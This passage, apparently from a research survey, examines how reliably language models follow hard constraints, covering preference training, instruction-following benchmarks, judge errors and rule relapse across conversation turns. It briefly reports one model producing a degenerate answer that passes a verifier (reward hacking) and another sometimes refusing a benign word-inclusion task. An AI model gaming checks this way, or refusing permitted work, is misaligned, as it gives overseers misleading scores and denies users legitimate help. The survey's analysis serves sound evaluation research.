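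Even a guarantee about every training pair is weak evidence about the answers a model writes in use. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, observes that a fixed set of pairs does not sample the model's own output. For example, if neither candidate in a pair asks a clarifying question, the pair cannot show how often the model would ask one instead of answering.

### One score for many merits

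A rater may notice that the 110-word answer is too long and choose it anyway because it mentions the baggage fee. The reward model gives the whole answer one score, so other merits can outweigh a broken rule. Razeghi makes a similar point about principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm". A single better-or-worse label does not show which principle was overridden, and in much preference data the stated principles conflict or do not settle which answer is better.

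Complying answers can win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. Suppose raters prefer the complying answer 60% of the time in nine pairs, but prefer the violating answer 99% of the time in a tenth. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the complying answer scores 0.41 higher in each of the nine pairs and 4.6 lower in the tenth. On average it scores about 0.1 lower, so the reward slightly favours breaking the rule. Shapira and colleagues show that this average difference, rather than the number of comparisons won, determines which way light training pushes the model.

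Among the models in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), those that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. Any single score has to weigh constraint satisfaction against quality, and an airline may want to penalize violations much more heavily than the average rater does. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) compared training with and without code checks in the reward and concluded that a learned reward model alone does not reliably validate hard constraints.

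### Rules that the raters cannot see

The raters may also not know about the rule. A rater who sees a conversation without the airline's policy will probably prefer an agent that changes a customer's ticket to one that refuses. Suppose changing the ticket scores 1 point higher than refusing at the 90% of airlines that allow it, and 3 points lower at the 10% that forbid it. A reward model that learns the average because its input doesn't distinguish the airlines will score changing the ticket 0.6 points higher, which is wrong for every airline that forbids it.

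Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, proposed making the context explicit. They note that human raters often agree on only about 65% of pairs, partly because each rater fills in missing context differently. Their method first identifies the context, such as the user's purpose or an operator's instructions, and then judges the answers in light of it. Let D(c) be the true reward difference between two answers in context c, D̂(c) the model's estimate of it, and ĉ the context the model assumes. Then

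|D(c) − D̂(ĉ)| ≤ |D(c) − D̂(c)| + |D̂(c) − D̂(ĉ)|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make given the correct context, and the second is the effect of assuming the wrong context. When the prompt states the rule, there is no need to guess it, so the second term should be zero, but the reward model must still give the rule enough weight.

Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in which the better of two responses depends on the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One essay is better if the criterion is nutritional and historical facts, and the other is better if the criterion is the effect on the food industry. Without the criterion, a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral chose the better response 51.0% of the time, which is about chance. Adding the criterion raised this to 86.7%, and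 training on such examples raised it to 98.5%.

The examples were deliberately easy to judge once the context was known. On Multifaceted Bench, a separate dataset built around varied system prompts, the same three figures were 51.6%, 67.9% and 78.7%. Seeing the context helps a great deal, but even the specially trained model chose wrongly in about one case in five. These figures show how often the reward model chose correctly, not how often a language model trained on its scores would break a rule.

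### A test with a two-part requirement

*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) appears to show a more basic failure. Mahesh asked models to complete sentences such as "The nurse was" in 8 to 15 words. A sentence passed if it contained at least one of ten "agentic" words, such as "confident", and at least one of ten "communal" words, such as "caring". Mahesh trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used 750 template sentences that met both word requirements, and DPO used 750 pairs in which only the chosen sentence did.

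After supervised fine-tuning, 99.87% of sentences passed, compared with 4.51% after DPO. Mahesh argues that preferences express a ranking, so they cannot encode a requirement for both A and B. Mahesh extends this conclusion to RLHF and two other preference methods, IPO and KTO, without testing them.

Preference training can teach a hard constraint. A reward model scores a whole sentence, so it can reserve high scores for sentences that contain both kinds of word. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO can represent any set of preferences that fits the Bradley-Terry model, including this one. DPO on the pairs with word limits also taught a hard constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues used DPO on checked pairs to raise compliance with several constraints at once, though rewarding compliance directly raised it more.

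A low starting point may explain much of the result. Mahesh also tested GPT-4o and two larger Llama models without further training, and none of them combined the two kinds of word. If Llama 3.1 8B initially did so once in 1,000 sentences, reaching 4.5% would mean DPO had multiplied the odds of passing by 47, while reaching 99.87% would take a factor of about 770,000. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it trains directly on passing sentences. Mahesh compared the two methods as alternatives, but developers normally use them in sequence, and Rafailov and colleagues advise first fitting the reference model to the preferred answers if no suitable fine-tuned model exists. The DPO run was also short, at about 140 updates, and used a quarter of the learning rate used for supervised fine-tuning.

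After DPO, 66% of the sentences contained neither kind of word. Mahesh suggests that the model had learned to write neutral text because it was safer, but the three untrained models left out both kinds of word in 80–87% of their sentences, so the tendency may predate training. The pairs did little to discourage it, because the rejected sentences were one-sided rather than neutral.

The prompt also never included the requirement, so the experiment tested whether training could instil a fixed habit, not whether the model could follow a context-dependent constraint. It does show that a small DPO run can satisfy its ranking objective while most outputs still violate the requirement.

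### Compliance before and after preference training

Models with published checkpoints allow a more realistic comparison. Pyatkin and colleagues report scores after each training stage for Tülu 3 8B, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1. Ettinger and colleagues do the same for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family. Like IFEval, IFBench tests constraints that code can check, but it uses less familiar ones. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judging model prefers the tested model's answers to a baseline model's.

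| Model and test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, IFBench | 20.7 | 25.5 | 28.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

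In Tülu 3, DPO improved compliance on both tests, so preference training can help. But the model still failed about 19% of IFEval and 75% of IFBench. In the odds formula, the improvements correspond to Δ/β of about 0.5 on IFEval and 0.3 on IFBench, far below the 3 in the earlier example. These are rough averages, and may combine prompts where the preferences favoured compliance with others where they favoured a violation.

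In Olmo 3 Think, both compliance scores fell by about two points after DPO, which may be noise. The training data may explain why they did not rise. For supervised fine-tuning, Ettinger and colleagues ran verifiers on the answers to prompts with precise constraints and kept only those that passed. About 11% of the DPO prompts also came from sets with precise constraints, but for these the stronger model's answer automatically counted as the better one. They filtered those chosen answers by topic and for mentions of other models' identities, but not for compliance with the constraints. Judges preferred both models' answers more often after DPO, by 21 points for Tülu 3 and 7 for Olmo 3, so judges can come to prefer a model's answers even when its compliance has not improved.

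## Constraint tests compared with general capability scores

In most tests of compliance, the tester attaches one or more constraints to an ordinary task and runs a verifier on the model's answer. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) established this design with IFEval, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They picked 25 constraint templates that a short program can check, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a required closing phrase. They attached one to three of these at random to each base task and had a language model remove illogical combinations and reword the prompts. Then they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

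### Scoring one answer by hand

Suppose a prompt asks what a basic ticket is and sets three constraints: use at most 15 words, include the word "fare", and end with the exact phrase "Safe travels." The model writes:

```
Sure, here it is:
A basic ticket is the cheapest fare and usually allows no changes.
**Safe travels.**
```

The double asterisks are markup for bold type. Under strict scoring, the program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. The answer has 18 words, so it breaks the length limit. It includes "fare", but it ends in asterisks instead of the required phrase. The constraint-level score is therefore 1/3 and the prompt-level score is 0.

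Under loose scoring, the program also checks edited versions of the answer, with the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these removed. A constraint counts as met if any of the eight versions, including the original, meets it. The answer has 14 words without its first line and ends correctly without its asterisks, so both scores rise to 1. It seems fair to overlook the bold type but not the length, because the reader still gets 18 words. Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring can produce such false passes, and treat it as a complement to strict scoring.

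IFEval gives each model four scores. In November 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 met 83.6% of individual constraints under strict scoring, and met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts. Loose scoring raised these figures to 85.4% and 79.3%.

The gap between GPT-4's two strict scores is about what we would expect if it met or failed each constraint independently. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) counts 305 IFEval prompts with one constraint, 179 with two and 57 with three. If GPT-4 had an independent 83.6% chance of meeting each constraint, it would have passed 76.4% of prompts. This suggests that its failures were not much concentrated in the same prompts, although prompts with at most three constraints provide only weak evidence of this.

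### Whether the drop on new constraints shows overfitting

By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. To test whether models had learned to follow constraints in general or only the 25 in IFEval, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench from 58 other constraints. Its 300 prompts mostly combine these with requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Some of the constraints resemble ordinary requests, such as filling in a template. Others are puzzles, such as including ten palindromes, using only words whose length is a prime number, or alternating words with odd and even numbers of syllables.

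Scores fell sharply. *STAIF* (2026) gives all four scores for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both tests:

| Scoring | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt level, strict | 87.8 | 38.7 |
| Prompt level, loose | 91.2 | 43.8 |
| Constraint level, strict | 91.1 | 42.1 |
| Constraint level, loose | 93.2 | 47.5 |

The drop is between 45 and 50 points regardless of the scoring method, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had a similar drop. GPT-4.1's IFBench score varies by nearly nine points depending on the scoring method, so published scores are comparable only if they use the same method.

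Pyatkin and colleagues interpret the drop as overfitting. The type of task and the grading stayed the same and only the constraints changed, so they conclude that most models had learned IFEval's constraints without learning to generalize. Some developers did train on such constraints. The technical report for the model Nemotron-4 340B, which Pyatkin and colleagues cite, describes making training data from IFEval's own list.

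One of their experiments gives more direct evidence. They trained Tülu 3 8B on IFEval's templates but with different numbers, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. The model consistently scored lower on IFEval than a copy trained on the same types of constraint with the test's range of numbers. A model's ability to follow a constraint can therefore depend partly on the values it saw in training. The experiment does not show how much this affects commercial models, whose training data are secret.

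But the new constraints are also harder, and Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included challenging ones. The difficulty lies in the individual constraints rather than their number, since 256 of the 300 prompts have only one and the other 44 have two. After DPO, Tülu 3 8B scored 45% on IFBench's counting constraints, 35% on format, 13% on sentences and 7% on words. Pyatkin and colleagues chose all of these constraints to be new to models, so novelty alone cannot explain why the model scored about six times as high on counting as on words.

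Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025), in *When Models Can't Follow*, found a similar spread when they ran 20 prompts of their own on 256 models. The models passed 66.9% of the tests in the "constraint compliance" category, but only 12.0% of those on manipulating strings of letters. Identifying a prime number above 10,000 was much easier (66.4%) than extracting letters from a word, reversing them and formatting the result (7.8%). Manipulating letters may be hard for language models because tokens often span several letters. The exact percentages are unreliable because each category contains only a few prompts.

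The drop probably has both causes, but how much each contributes cannot be determined from the total scores. A better comparison would use constraints that appear in similar form in both tests, such as a word count, a choice from fixed options and an instruction to repeat the request. If a model did much worse on IFBench's versions, unfamiliarity would be the likely reason. If it did about equally well, the drop would come mainly from the puzzles.

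### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

In 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. OpenAI's o3 was an exception, outscoring even the models that Pyatkin and colleagues had trained specifically on such constraints, which reached about 54%. By May 2026, models from several companies scored above 70%. Ai2 (2026), the institute where most of IFBench's developers work, reported figures from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis: 82.9% for xAI's Grok 4.20, 77–78% for recent Google models and 75.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and the open-weight model MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9%.

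The top score rose by only about one prompt in 300 between May and November. Part of the earlier rise may come from targeted training, since Pyatkin and colleagues released similar constraints for training.

Ai2 wrote in May that IFBench had not saturated, and quoted an Artificial Analysis staff member in support. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the benchmark from its main index "due to saturation", saying it no longer distinguished leading models well enough. The firm still runs it on new releases. Saturation here refers only to ranking models, and even the leading model fails about one prompt in six, which is too often for an airline to rely on it to follow a ticket rule.

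### Constraint scores beside the Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other work into a single number. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 all scored 57 on it, three points behind GPT-5.5. On IFBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 73.9%, while the leading Claude models, including Opus 4.7, scored 54.3% to 58.6%. Opus 4.7 therefore scored at least 15 points below two models with the same Index score. A score from 300 prompts has a margin of error of about five or six points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The Index included IFBench at the time, which should have brought the two rankings closer together.

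Size made little difference within a family of models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, scored 77.2%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored in the same narrow band as the much stronger Opus 4.7. If general capability determined these scores, the larger models should have been well ahead. Differences in how each company trains its models seem a better explanation. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers invest heavily in coding and tool use, and that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product. That is a practitioner's judgement, but it fits the way scores cluster by family.

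Newer open-weight models show the same kind of mismatch. *InfiX-V1* (November 2026), a technical report, lists IFBench scores of 73.6% for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and 59.9% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The two models were close on the science test GPQA (92.1% and 90.9%), and GLM-5.3 Flash did better on the logic test AutoLogi (90.7% against 83.9%).

These comparisons show that a model's rank on capability does not determine its rank on IFBench. But they cover only strong models, so compliance could still rise with capability across the whole range from weak to strong. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), which tested 11 models as coding agents, found a strong positive correlation between following instructions and producing working code. Despite this correlation, every model satisfied a full set of procedural constraints much less often than a full set of functional requirements.

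A general capability score also depends on which tests it includes. When Artificial Analysis shifted its Index toward agent tasks in June, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 57 to 46, while GPT-5.5's fell from 60 to 55. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general tests. One of its nine components gives no credit for a task if the agent violates a guardrail while doing it, so the overall score already measures some compliance.

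A model can score high on IFBench and still give a bad answer. *LIFT* (2026) criticizes IFEval and IFBench for leaving the main task out of the score. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* reports an extreme case from DeepSeek V4 Pro. A panel of three judging models rated its answer to one request 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model's whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the constraint check but received a quality rating of 2.00. All the models in this comparison answered well without the added constraints, so a general inability to answer does not explain the lower quality of the high scorers' answers.

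Following some constraints unavoidably lowers the quality of an answer, since one made of palindromes cannot explain much. A model can score low on IFBench because it prioritizes a useful answer over an arbitrary rule, but it might still follow a practical rule such as a refund limit. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints can seem contrived because they included only those that code can check. IFBench is therefore better evidence of how precisely a model controls its text than of whether it obeys rules with a practical purpose.

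### Tests with realistic requirements

Two newer tests use requirements closer to those people set at work. The first is *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). Experts wrote its 1,645 prompts, many with a long conversation attached, and gave each a rubric of up to 20 yes/no criteria for the final answer. One rubric from the project checks whether an answer recommends five to eight hikes, orders them by duration, and replaces two trails from the previous answer. OpenAI's o3-mini judges each criterion separately, and an answer passes only if it meets them all.

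GPT-5 scored highest at 77.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 74.7%. GPT-4.1 scored 62.9%, between its results on IFEval and IFBench. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the single-turn prompts but 72.8% of those that tested instructions in a system prompt, where an operator such as the airline would put its rules. These figures probably understate success in ordinary use, because the experts kept only prompts on which a model had failed.

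The second test, ComplexConstraints, comes from Surge AI, a data vendor that also supplied the prompts for AdvancedIF. It has 75 expert-written prompts and 1,559 rubric items, or about 21 per prompt. Many of the requirements depend on one another. In one task, the model must equip an office for six people on £3,000, with a cap of £500 per person for everyone except the boss. It must also prioritize standing desks, provide for an employee's medical needs, and present the result as an email with prices and totals. A more expensive desk for one person uses up more of that person's £500 and leaves less for the others. Some rules apply only under certain conditions, such as an automatic refund for customers with a low balance unless their fraud score is too high.

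Surge AI reported that top models scored under 40%. Another vendor, Nanonets, reproduces Surge AI's ranking of 3 June 2026 on its *Benchmark results* page, and the top model there scored just above 40%. The table shows that ranking beside the scores from May.

| Model | Intelligence Index | IFBench | ComplexConstraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 75.9% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 77.1% | 40.4% |
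| GPT-5.4 | 57 | 73.9% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | 54.3–58.6% | 33.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | – | 82.9% | 16.9% |

Grok 4.20 led on IFBench but scored less than half as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro on ComplexConstraints, while Opus 4.7 came much closer to the top. Constraint following is evidently not a single skill that produces the same ranking on every test. The details are less certain because the tests may have used different versions or settings of the same model, which could also explain the odd result for GPT-5.4. With only 75 prompts, the margin of error is about 11 points for scores near 40%, so the order of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 could easily change.

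The scores are low partly because the rubrics are long. Each score is almost certainly the share of prompts on which every item passed, since a model with only 4 billion parameters met 57.9% of individual items on a similar set. Gemini 3 Pro passed 83.4% of AdvancedIF's single-turn prompts, which have 7.4 criteria on average. If failures are independent, it met each criterion about 97.6% of the time, and at that rate it would pass about 60% of prompts with 21 items. On this rough estimate, the number of items explains about half the gap between 83.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 40.4%, and harder items could explain the rest.

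ComplexConstraints also measures more than compliance. A model that breaks a rule in a staff schedule may have ignored the rule, or it may have tried and failed to find a schedule that satisfies all the rules. The second failure is a planning failure, which greater general capability should reduce. Some rubric items are not explicit constraints. For example, Surge AI expects a model to infer that staff with religious dietary restrictions should not prepare pork.

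Surge AI sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in the result. In the same announcement, it reported how much a model improved after training on a companion data set. It also wrote there that leading models had largely mastered the kind of constraint in AdvancedIF, although GPT-5 had failed more than a fifth of that test in 2025. The prompts are public, so other researchers can check how reasonable they are.

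### Errors by the judge

AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints both rely on a model to judge responses. AdvancedIF reports an F1 score of 0.723 for o3-mini's verdicts compared with those of human experts. F1 combines how often the experts agree when the judge gives a certain verdict with how often the judge gives that verdict when the experts do. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. Llama 4 Maverick, without special training as a judge, scored 0.515.

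Small judging errors add up when an answer must pass every criterion. If a judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each criterion that an answer meets, a flawless model would pass only 86% of AdvancedIF's single-turn prompts and 66% of ComplexConstraints prompts. A judge that overlooks a broken rule raises scores by passing answers that should fail. A judge's F1 score does not show which kind of error is more common, so researchers cannot use it to correct a model's result.

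Such errors affect comparisons within one model less. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 models as coding agents on 60 tasks, three times each. Code alone settled only about 13% of the verdicts, and GPT-5.2 helped decide the rest. Differences between neighbouring models in the ranking were too small to be reliable. But all 12 models did worse on rules that opposed their usual behaviour, scoring an average of 5.8 points below their overall accuracy. The overall score therefore overstates how well models follow the rules that an operator most needs to state.

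## Compliance when the wording, the number of rules or the conversation changes

The scores so far come from fixed prompts, but an airline's customers word their requests in many ways, its policy grows longer, some of its rules conflict, and a customer may change an instruction mid-conversation. Researchers have tested each of these conditions separately.

### Wording

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on "cousin prompts", which ask for nearly the same thing in slightly different ways. A language model wrote nine cousins of each IFEval prompt. Three cousins reword the original. Three add a compatible extra instruction, which the grader ignores. Three change a detail, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", and the grader adjusts to match.

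Their measure, reliable@k, gives each group of k cousins a single score:

reliable@k = 1 if pass(y₁) + … + pass(y_k) = k, and 0 otherwise

Here pass(yⱼ) is 1 if the answer to the j-th prompt meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. The published figure is the average over all groups. If a model passes 10, 10, 9 and 7 prompts in four groups of ten, it has passed 90% of the prompts, but its reliable@10 is 50%. Unlike pass^k, reliable@k mainly measures the effect of differences between prompts, because Dong and colleagues ran each prompt once and by default had the model choose the most likely token at every step.

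| Model | IFEval accuracy | reliable@10 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 55% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 62% |

Part of each fall comes from requiring ten passes at once. If failures were independent, GPT-5 would have fallen further, to 66%, so its failures cluster in certain groups. Small changes still matter. When a group contained only the original and its three rewordings, GPT-5 passed 90.4% of groups, and in 5.5% it passed the original but failed at least one rewording. The pass rate was 88.7% for changed details and 86.5% for extra instructions.

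Most models handled rewordings best, which suggests that they fail less from misunderstanding the request than from other causes. Dong and colleagues think the other changes make an answer harder to plan and produce. In a pilot experiment, they varied the word limit in 48 prompts to Qwen3-8B, ten words at a time. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many answers fail, even though any answer that meets the first limit also meets the second.

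An operator cannot easily find out in advance, by asking the model, which wordings it will fail to follow. Dong and colleagues had two small models rate how likely they were to comply with a prompt. When a model followed one prompt but not another, it had rated the followed prompt higher only 52–55% of the time. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations ranked such pairs correctly 76% of the time.

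Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on further cousins of the IFEval prompts raised its reliable@10 above 45%, while fine-tuning on general instruction data slightly lowered it. Dong and colleagues removed only exact copies of the test prompts from the training set, so the result shows that training on very similar prompts helps, but it does not show whether the gain would carry over to an airline's policy.

### Number, type and position of rules

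*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFScale, a test in which a model must write a business report that includes N given words, such as "accountability". N rises from 10 to 500, and a program searches the report for each word. Of 20 models, the best included 68% of the words at N = 500. The top two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, included nearly all the words until N reached 150 or more, then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily as N rose, and the weakest models began leaving out words while N was still small.

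Models mostly left words out instead of using a variant such as "accountable". With 150 to 200 words on the list, they missed later words more often than earlier ones, but with 300 or more the errors were more evenly spread. Losing track of instructions may not explain every omission. With 500 words on the list, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

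Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a rerun from about May 2026. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents, first retested three of the original models and got scores within 3 points of the old ones on short lists and within about 10 points at N = 500. The newer models it tested next included all 500 words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits.

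| Model | Result on longer lists |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began to omit words at about 750 and omitted nearly half at 2,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Included only about half at 5,000, and sometimes refused the task |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Did very well up to 5,000, then often used up its output budget on reasoning |
| GPT-5.5 | Included 99% up to 5,000, with one dip at 4,000, then sometimes stopped partway |

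Arize puts the practical limit at 200–300 rules in 2025 and close to 2,000 a year later. This is strong evidence that compliance grows with general progress. With 500 rules, omissions fell from about 160 to none, which is full compliance and not just a better average. Arize also retested the old models, so a change in method is unlikely to have produced the gain. Developers have little reason to train a model to fit thousands of arbitrary words into a report, although they could have trained on IFScale, which had been public since July 2025.

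Arize, a vendor, ran the test with fairly few calls, 92 to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, but errors of a few points would hardly matter beside a tenfold change. The test covers only the inclusion of named items, a more important limitation that Arize acknowledges. The scores for longer lists also measure the share of individual constraints met, so a report that includes 99% of 5,000 words still lacks 50 of them.

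Keyword rules are among the easiest to combine with others, because the model has to satisfy each one only once, anywhere in the text, and doing so rarely interferes with another rule. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found that with each added constraint, performance fell twice as much, as a share of its baseline, for structural rules as for rules about words. The strongest of the 15 models fell below 50% success at seven simultaneous constraints.

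How often a rule applies also affects compliance. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, had GPT-4o mini copy meaningless text while replacing certain words with others. The model could get 95% of replacements right with about 37 replacement rules, but with only 18 or 19 when the text was as full as possible of words to replace. A ticket rule that applies to every booking in a long conversation is more like these rules than like a requirement to use a keyword once.

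*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested prompts with 10 to 160 rules modelled on IFEval's, and varied the rules' format and whether they were in the system prompt or the user's message. According to Kutomanov's survey of the field, once a prompt contained 80 rules, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one, regardless of the rules' format or placement. The study and the IFScale rerun used different models and different rules, so the contrast with 500 perfectly followed keywords is only suggestive.

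Keyword tests also cannot show which kinds of rules a model fails to follow. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 constraints like those a company might set for its marketing emails, product reviews and internal memos. Their benchmark, MOSAIC, has 4,000 prompts, each combining 1 to 20 of these constraints. They tested seven models, most of them small or from early 2025.

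Compliance depended heavily on the type of constraint. All seven models kept sentences under 25 words at least 99% of the time. When told to organize the text into lists using only dashes, Llama 3.3 70B complied 99% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 42% and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 7%. Some constraints also interfered with each other. Most models had more trouble reaching a set readability level when they also had to use given keywords, probably because the keywords were often long or technical.

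Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek followed constraints near the start of the list more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral did better on later ones. Moving the most important rule to the top of a prompt may therefore improve compliance with it in one model and reduce it in another. Compliance varied erratically between 7 and 15 constraints and fell in nearly every model beyond 15. The drop may be due to the number of constraints itself or to interference between them, which also increases in longer lists.

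MOSAIC probably overstates compliance with soft constraints. Every model scored at least 99% on rules such as "use unambiguous language", but Purpura and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate compliance from 1 to 10 and counted any score from the middle of the scale upwards as a pass. Model judges can also pass far too many answers when prompts contain long lists of rules. Kutomanov cites an experiment with ten rules per prompt in which a judging model passed 65.7% of answers, while checks written in code passed 21.3%.

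### Conflicting rules

Longer lists are also more likely to contain conflicting rules. In one prompt from *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, a user asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. A model can't follow both rules, so the best response is to point out the conflict and ask which one to keep. The benchmark has 100 detailed instructions and 864 conflicting constraints to add to them, one or several at a time.

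He and colleagues first asked each model directly whether an instruction contained a conflict. DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 score of 91.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%, while random guessing would score about 49%. They then gave the models the instructions to carry out. Although DeepSeek-R1 was the best at detecting conflicts, it answered without mentioning them 96% of the time when the prompt contained one or two, compared with 97.5% for GPT-4o and 53% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Claude asked for clarification in 36% of cases and explained how it had resolved the conflict in another 9%.

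When two rules contradicted each other, models that answered anyway tended to follow the later one. GPT-4o met the original constraint 87% of the time when nothing contradicted it, 65% when the contradicting rule came before it and 44% when that rule came after it. Both rules were in the same user message, so these results don't show whether a customer could override an airline's policy by contradicting it later.

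A prompt can make models ask about conflicting instructions, but it also leads them to ask unnecessary questions. He et al. added an instruction to check for conflicts and ask about them. GPT-4o then asked for clarification on 96% of the instructions with a conflict and 40% of those without one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 82% and 28%, respectively.

Preference training is one plausible cause, as Razeghi's point about clarifying questions suggests. If raters mostly compare finished emails, the model learns which email is better, and spotting the conflict doesn't affect the reward.

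### Rules that change during a conversation

Sometimes two rules conflict only because the user has changed one of them. A customer might ask for replies in capital letters and later withdraw the request. The model then has to keep following the rules still in force and stop applying the withdrawn one. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, uses the term "relapse" for a failure to stop applying the withdrawn rule.

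In Zhu's test, the model must write code that includes several extra helper functions, and then one of these requirements is withdrawn. The small model Qwen3-8B still wrote the unwanted function in 1% of cases when there had been two such requirements, 24% with five and 40% with eight. Sometimes it wrote the function right beside a comment saying the function had been removed. The error did not become more common as more turns followed the withdrawal, so the model was not gradually forgetting the change.

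Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, tried to train this failure away. Their conversations have four to eight turns in which a user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules. After each turn t, a program works out two sets: Aₜ, the rules in force, and Rₜ, the rules that the user has withdrawn or replaced. They define three measures:

- Persistence is the share of rules in Aₜ that the reply meets.
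- Relapse is the share of rules in Rₜ that the reply still meets. It leaves out rules that more than 10% of ordinary replies would meet by chance.
- A conversation succeeds if every reply meets every active rule and none relapses.

Suppose the customer first asks for capitals and at most 80 words, then withdraws the request for capitals. A 70-word reply in capitals scores 1 on both persistence and relapse, so the conversation fails. The relapse measure is sometimes too strict. If the customer raises the limit from 80 words to 120, the old limit moves into Rₜ, and a 70-word reply counts as a relapse even though the customer has no reason to object.

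Before any training, Llama 3.1 8B met 89% of active rules in the first turn and 65% in the eighth. Telling it to write down the current rules before each reply made things worse, because its list was right only 0.3% of the time. Varshney and Yadav therefore trained it in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned the model on single prompts with constraints, on summarizing conversations into a list of active and withdrawn rules, and on replying when given the correct list.
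2. The model wrote its own lists and replies for new conversations. They kept a turn only if the list was exactly right, the reply met every active rule and it did not relapse, then fine-tuned the model on those turns.
3. They ran DPO on 931 pairs of the model's own replies. In about 70% of pairs, the rejected reply followed a withdrawn rule. In the rest, it broke an active one. The chosen reply always passed every check.

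The table shows results on 300 new conversations with 18 types of rule, six of which were absent from training. In the last row, a program gave the untrained model a correct list of active rules at every turn.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Conversations that succeed | Relapse | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.0% | 13.0% | 79.9% |
| After stage 2 | 32.7% | 24.6% | 85.3% |
| After stage 3 | 37.0% | 9.4% | 83.4% |
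| Untrained, with a correct list | 39.0% | 14.8% | 87.7% |

The first two stages taught the model to keep the list but not to act on it. The list was exactly right in 92% of turns for familiar types of constraint, yet relapse, where the model obeys a constraint the user has withdrawn, had roughly doubled. Fine-tuning on single prompts alone also raised relapse, to 16.4%, apparently because practice at obeying constraints made the model continue after they were withdrawn. Filtering out bad replies did not help, because the training data then contained no relapses marked as wrong.

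DPO supplied that signal in 59 training steps. When Varshney and Yadav shuffled half the labels in the pairs, relapse stayed at 24%, so the gain did not come from extra training alone. When they used only pairs about active rules, relapse rose to 28%. This agrees with the earlier experiment on preference pairs with word limits.

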